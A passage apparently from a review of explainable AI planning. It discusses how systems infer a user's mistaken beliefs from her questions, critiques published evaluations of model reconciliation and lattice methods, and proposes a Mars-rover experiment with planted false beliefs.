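Silence is usually weaker evidence than a question. Suppose that, after hearing about the charge, an operator is as likely as not to know that the panels are off. She has a 50% chance of asking about recharging at the rock if she does not know, and a 5% chance if she does. A question would raise the probability that she does not know from 50% to 91%, but silence would lower it only to 34%. If she had only a 10% chance of asking when she does not know, silence would lower that probability only to 49%.

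Tang and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of what stopping can mean, because participants could end the conversation after two rounds. The 44 who did so had given the assistant's arguments an average trust of 0.63 in the second round, compared with 0.55 for the 99 who continued. Those who stopped were somewhat more convinced on average, but their average trust was still well below 0.9, which stood for almost complete trust. Some may have just wanted to finish, since the payment was the same either way.

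## Testing whether the recovered model is right

A system can answer a user well and still be wrong about what she believed. For example, it might wrongly conclude that the operator who thinks the rover recharged this morning had never heard of the charge requirement. A full answer about the charge would still correct her, so her satisfaction with it would not reveal the system's mistake.

An evaluation can measure four different things:

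- *Speed and size:* how long the system takes to find an explanation, and how much it tells the user.
- *Satisfaction or acceptance:* whether she likes the explanation, trusts the system or agrees with the plan.
- *Task performance:* whether she does better at some task with the explanation.
- *Accuracy of the recovered model:* whether the system's estimate matches what she believed before it answered.

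Only the accuracy of the recovered model tests the inference from a foil to a belief, and researchers have rarely measured it.

### Benchmarks with simulated users

In their 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the lattice method on five standard planning domains, with 30 problems in each. For each problem, they built a lattice from a random half of the domain's predicates and looked for explanations that refuted one, two or four foils. They compared the greedy algorithm with an exhaustive search that always finds the explanation with the lowest cost, meaning the fewest changes to the user's model. The table shows the averages for four foils.

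| Domain | Cost, exhaustive search | Cost, greedy algorithm | Time, exhaustive search | Time, greedy algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 17.2 | 18.5 | 25.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Rover | 10.9 | 11.4 | 203.8 s | 49.3 s |
| Satellite | 43.3 | 43.9 | 18.7 s | 5.9 s |
| Woodworking | 28.6 | 30.4 | 24.7 s | 12.1 s |
| Sokoban | 136.4 | 141.9 | 8.8 s | 5.2 s |

In Satellite, the greedy algorithm found explanations in about 68% less time than the exhaustive search, and their cost was about 1.4% higher. The largest increase in cost was about 7%, in Barman. With a single foil, the greedy algorithm was slower than the exhaustive search in three of the five domains, because it first has to work out which foils each predicate refutes. The explanations were much shorter than a full account of the missing details. In Rover, refuting four foils took about 11 changes, while restoring every missing predicate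 would have taken more than 160.

These results concern speed and size. To generate each foil, the researchers picked a random model from the lattice and had a planner find a plan that worked in that model but not in the full one. Each simulated user's model was therefore among the candidates, the plan she named worked in it, and she had no reason to name a plan other than the one she expected. Because the setup guaranteed all three assumptions behind the inference, the benchmarks could not show how often they hold for people.

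The researchers knew which model had produced each foil, but they did not measure how well the foils identified it. The foils would probably have left many possible models. In the Rover domain, the lattice was built from 12 predicates, so a complete lattice would have 4,096 models. A foil that failed on only one predicate would leave 2,048 of them.

A smaller test covered foils that work but have too high a plan cost. In four domains with five problems each, the search took between 7 and 10 seconds on average. The researchers generated these foils with a planner or wrote them by hand, so again no user was involved. Winikoff also measured explanation length by computer, using 1,000 random trees of goals and actions. Once the full explanations had more than ten reasons, the typical contrastive explanation hardly grew.

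### Abstract explanations in a puzzle game

Sreedharan and colleagues also ran a study with 28 students, again using a version of Sokoban with a switch. The students knew which actions were available but not what each one did or required. When they tried an action that could not run, they received an explanation. Half saw the complete state, all the action's preconditions and the full model of the game. The other half saw only the parts that involved one failed precondition, along with any they had already learned about.

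The group with abstract explanations finished in 163.5 seconds on average, compared with 200.9 for the group with full details. The abstract group also reported a lower workload, 8.4 against 10.1 on a standard questionnaire that combines six ratings. Most of this difference came from mental demand. The abstract group reported a higher workload on two of the six ratings, performance and physical demand.

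The researchers describe the difference in mental demand as particularly significant, but they report no significance test, p-value or measure of spread for any of these results. With 14 people in each group, a few slow players could account for much of the difference in time.

The study supports giving people less detail, but it did not test whether the system could recover a student's model. The system treated the moves a student had made so far as her foil, ran them in the full model and picked one of the failed preconditions at random. It did not estimate what she believed, and the researchers did not ask her. She may have thought the failed move would work, or tried it to find out what it did.

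### When an explanation does worse than none

Winikoff's human study measured what people thought of explanations. He recruited participants online and received 161 responses, then excluded 30 people who failed attention checks and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104. Each participant read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones, and a third none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six scenarios.

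| What Winikoff tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference for contrastive over full explanations | Yes in two scenarios, the reverse in two, no clear preference in two |
| Higher ratings for quality or level of detail | No significant difference in any scenario |
| More trust in the system with contrastive than with full explanations | Yes for both: a median of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot, and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone, out of 5 |
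| A stronger feeling of understanding the system | In one scenario of six |
| More confidence that the system had acted correctly | In two scenarios of six |
| More trust with an explanation than without | No significant difference |
| More confidence with an explanation than without | No, and full explanations lowered it in two scenarios |
| Link between trust in technology and trust in each system | Yes, with correlations of 0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the drone |

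The evidence about understanding is weak. The one significant result had a p-value of 0.041, and six independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 26% of the time even if there were no effect. The question also measured how well participants thought they understood the system, not what they believed about it.

Full explanations did worse than no explanation in two scenarios, one with the robot and one with the drone. Contrastive explanations did not differ significantly from no explanation in either scenario. Winikoff suspects that an explanation can reduce trust and confidence if it is too long or complex.

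When participants compared full and contrastive explanations in the same two scenarios, they preferred the full ones. For the pancake robot, Winikoff suggests that the contrastive explanation may have used the wrong foil. It explained why the robot flipped the pancake with a spatula rather than by throwing it. It left out that the pancake was ready, because the pancake has to be ready in either case. A participant who was wondering why the robot didn't wait would have needed that information.

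This plausibly explains the preference, but Winikoff did not record what participants had expected the robot to do. It can't explain the drop in confidence, because a full explanation does not depend on a foil. Still, it shows why a test of the inference should record each person's expectation. Otherwise, researchers cannot tell whether an explanation failed because it was badly written or because it answered a question the person did not have.

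### People with the wrong map

In a study published in 2019, Chakraborti and colleagues tested model reconciliation with people in a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building and its commander outside had different maps.

One part was the exercise mentioned earlier, in which participants explained a robot's routes to a teammate. Unlike the ten participants who had to be brief, the other 12 mostly listed every difference between the maps. Some participants added their own explanations, such as comparisons between the route and particular alternatives the teammate might have in mind.

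In the other part, 27 participants played the commander. They saw the robot's route and a map that might differ from the robot's, and had to decide whether the route was the best one or merely possible. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for an explanation. Participants who requested an explanation usually gave the right answer, and most said that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand. However, every participant could request explanations, so the study had no comparison group without them.

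Some of the routes were already the best ones on the participant's own map, so they should not have surprised her. Participants still asked for an explanation in about a third of these cases. A system that took every request as a sign of a mistaken belief would have been wrong in these cases. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute the requests partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to people's imperfect planning. The figure rests on only 40 cases, and participants clicked a button instead of naming an alternative.

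Later work has often cited the study as evidence for model reconciliation in general. Sarwar, for example, cites it to show that the approach is natural and effective for explaining plans to people. The study does support using such explanations, but the researchers had given the robot the commander's map, so it did not have to work out what she believed. They state that evaluating learned mental models was outside the study's scope.

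### Comparing estimates with what people believe

No published study appears to have recovered planning models from users' own foils and compared them with independent reports of what those users believed. Tang and colleagues say the original 2018 lattice method estimates the user's mental model from a foil, but the 2021 benchmarks and user study did not test such an estimate.

The closest comparison is in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, which tests a personalised version of the method for updating on trust and certainty. Its 184 participants took part in four or five rounds of the same kind of discussion about a venue that Tang and colleagues used in their 2024 study. The system fitted two parameters to each participant's early rounds, then predicted how that participant would rank the four views of the venue in a later round. This is a fairer test than the 2024 study's, which fitted and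 tested on the same answers.

Predictions for the fourth round were significantly better after three rounds of data than after one or two. Personalised parameters also worked better than one shared set in rounds two to four, although not in round five. But the system had much more direct evidence than a planner would get from a foil, since participants told it how confident they were in each argument. They also chose from prepared replies and ranked prepared views, so the study did not test whether the system could find a belief that nobody had listed.

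*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models, does include planted false beliefs. It has 390 cases, written by a language model, in which a user asks for something that would help only if her belief were true. In one, a program reports that a package is missing, and the user asks an assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment. Her request resembles a foil because it makes sense in her model but fails in the real situation.

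The benchmark scores the assistant's guess about the user's belief separately from its solution. On the cases about preferences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 out of 100 for beliefs and 29 for solutions when it saw only the request and what the user had observed. After ten turns of conversation, it scored 67 for beliefs and 78 for solutions. Ruan and colleagues conclude that an assistant can solve the problem without understanding what the user believed.

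They also gave the assistants other users' beliefs and background information. This made the assistants' solutions worse on average than giving them none, so a wrong estimate can do more harm than no estimate. However, language models wrote the users' beliefs and requests, and another language model scored the answers. Its belief scores agreed with those of human experts in 87% of a sample, but real users with the same beliefs might not have made the same requests.

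In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) created 500 planning problems in five domains and gave the simulated user two to four false beliefs about the initial state. They kept a problem only if the user's plan worked in her model and failed in the robot's. They then gave language models both models and her plan, and asked them to identify her unstated goals. The best result was in a rover domain, where Qwen3.5-27B found 75% of the hidden goals but identified the exact set in only 56% of the problems.

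The language models received the user's false beliefs and had to infer her goals, which is the reverse of what a planner needs. But the scoring would suit a test of belief recovery. Sikes and Sreedharan counted the hidden goals that a model found, the problems in which it found exactly the right set, and the answers that included wrong goals. A system that lists many possible errors may find the planted one by luck, so wrong guesses should count against it.

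Asking the user questions did not always help. With questions, Gemma-4-26B found exactly the right hidden goals in 55% of Blocksworld problems, up from 18% without them. But Qwen's share in the rover domain fell from 56% to 52%, and both models added wrong goals to more of their answers. A language model played the user, and it sometimes listed all the user's goals and sometimes gave misleading answers, so results with real users could be quite different.

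### A direct test

A direct test would give people a known false belief, let them ask whatever they like and check whether the system recovers that belief. The Mars rover would suit this well, because several different errors lead to the same question. Researchers could write four versions of a short manual and give each participant one of them:

- a correct version;
- one that leaves out the charge requirement;
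- one that says the rover recharged this morning;
- one that says driving charges the battery.

The experiment could then run as follows:

1. Participants read their manual and practise on problems that do not involve the charge. Half of them write down the plan they expect from the rover.
2. The rover proposes to go to the lander first. Participants type any question they have, or none.
3. Before the rover answers, participants say whether statements such as "The rover can take a sample at 50% charge" are true. They can also answer that they don't know.
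4. People who have not seen the manuals write each foil down formally. The recovery method then estimates the participant's model from the foil alone.
5. Participants say which plan they expect for a second task, and the system predicts their answer.
6. The rover answers the original question, and the system predicts the participant's next foil, if she has one.

Other researchers have used parts of this design. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), 150 participants taught a virtual robot a puzzle and had to state their intentions at every step. For *HugAgent* (2025), people rated the reasons behind their opinions and separately explained them to a chatbot, so researchers could compare the ratings with what a model inferred from the conversation.

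The true-or-false statements are necessary because a participant may misread the manual or doubt it. They also help because, as *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) points out, a learned model may use concepts that the user's mental model lacks. The system's estimate can be correct in substance even if its fluents mean nothing to the participant, so comparing answers is fairer than comparing formulas. But the statements might make her notice the charge, so half of the participants should see them only at the end.

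All three false manuals make the direct route look valid, so the first question may not distinguish them, but the second task should. Suppose the rover is already at another rock, and the participant can see that its charge is 50%.

| Manual | Expected plan for the second task |
|---|---|
| Correct | Go to the lander, reset, return and sample |
| No charge requirement | Sample at once |
| Recharged this morning | Go to the lander, reset, return and sample |
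| Driving charges the battery | Drive away and back, then sample |

A system that assumes every user of the direct route is unaware of the requirement would predict that they all sample immediately, and it would be right about only one group. The lattice method would have this problem because its models can only leave the charge out. A method that allows for false beliefs could at least keep all three errors as possibilities.

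Researchers should score the results by checking how often the system's estimate includes the planted error. They should also count the models that remain, because a system that never rules any out will always include the right one. In the eight-model lattice from earlier, the direct route leaves four models.

The *logarithmic score* combines both measures. It is the logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the participant's actual model, averaged over all participants. Scores closer to zero are better. The table uses base-2 logarithms to compare three imaginary systems that choose among eight models.

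| What the system does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gives all eight models the same probability | −3.0 |
| Gives 95% to a set of four models, which includes the right one 95% of the time | −2.3 |
| Gives 60% to a single model, which is right 60% of the time | −2.1 |

A system that gave 100% probability to a single model and was wrong even once would score minus infinity. This penalty is severe but reasonable, because such a system could never correct its mistake from later foils.

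The group with the correct manual is just as important. Anyone in this group who asks about the direct route has overlooked something, has another reason to ask or did not take in the manual. Their answers to the true-or-false statements would help to distinguish these cases. Researchers could then also measure how often people overlook something, which a system needs to know to judge how likely a question is to come from a false belief.

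The system's predictions of the next foil also need to be compared with predictions based on what other participants asked. If most participants ask about the solar cells next, a system could predict this without knowing anything about the individual. The recovered model is useful only if its predictions are better than those.

The plans participants wrote down would show which assumption had failed when the system was wrong. If a participant's foil differs from her written plan, she may not have expected the foil. If the foil fails in the model her manual describes, and she believed the manual, she made a planning error. If her answers reveal a belief that none of the candidate models contains, the set of models was too small. Researchers should also ask her which alternative she had in mind, because Besch and Gerstenberg's experiments show only how listeners interpret a question.

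The experiment would need many participants, since some will not name an alternative. In the RADAR-X study, only 12 of 35 students asked about their own plan. At that rate, collecting 50 foils from each of the three groups with a false manual would take almost 440 people. Researchers could first test the recovery method on simulated users whose models they know. If the method cannot find the planted error when all three assumptions hold, it is unlikely to find it with people.
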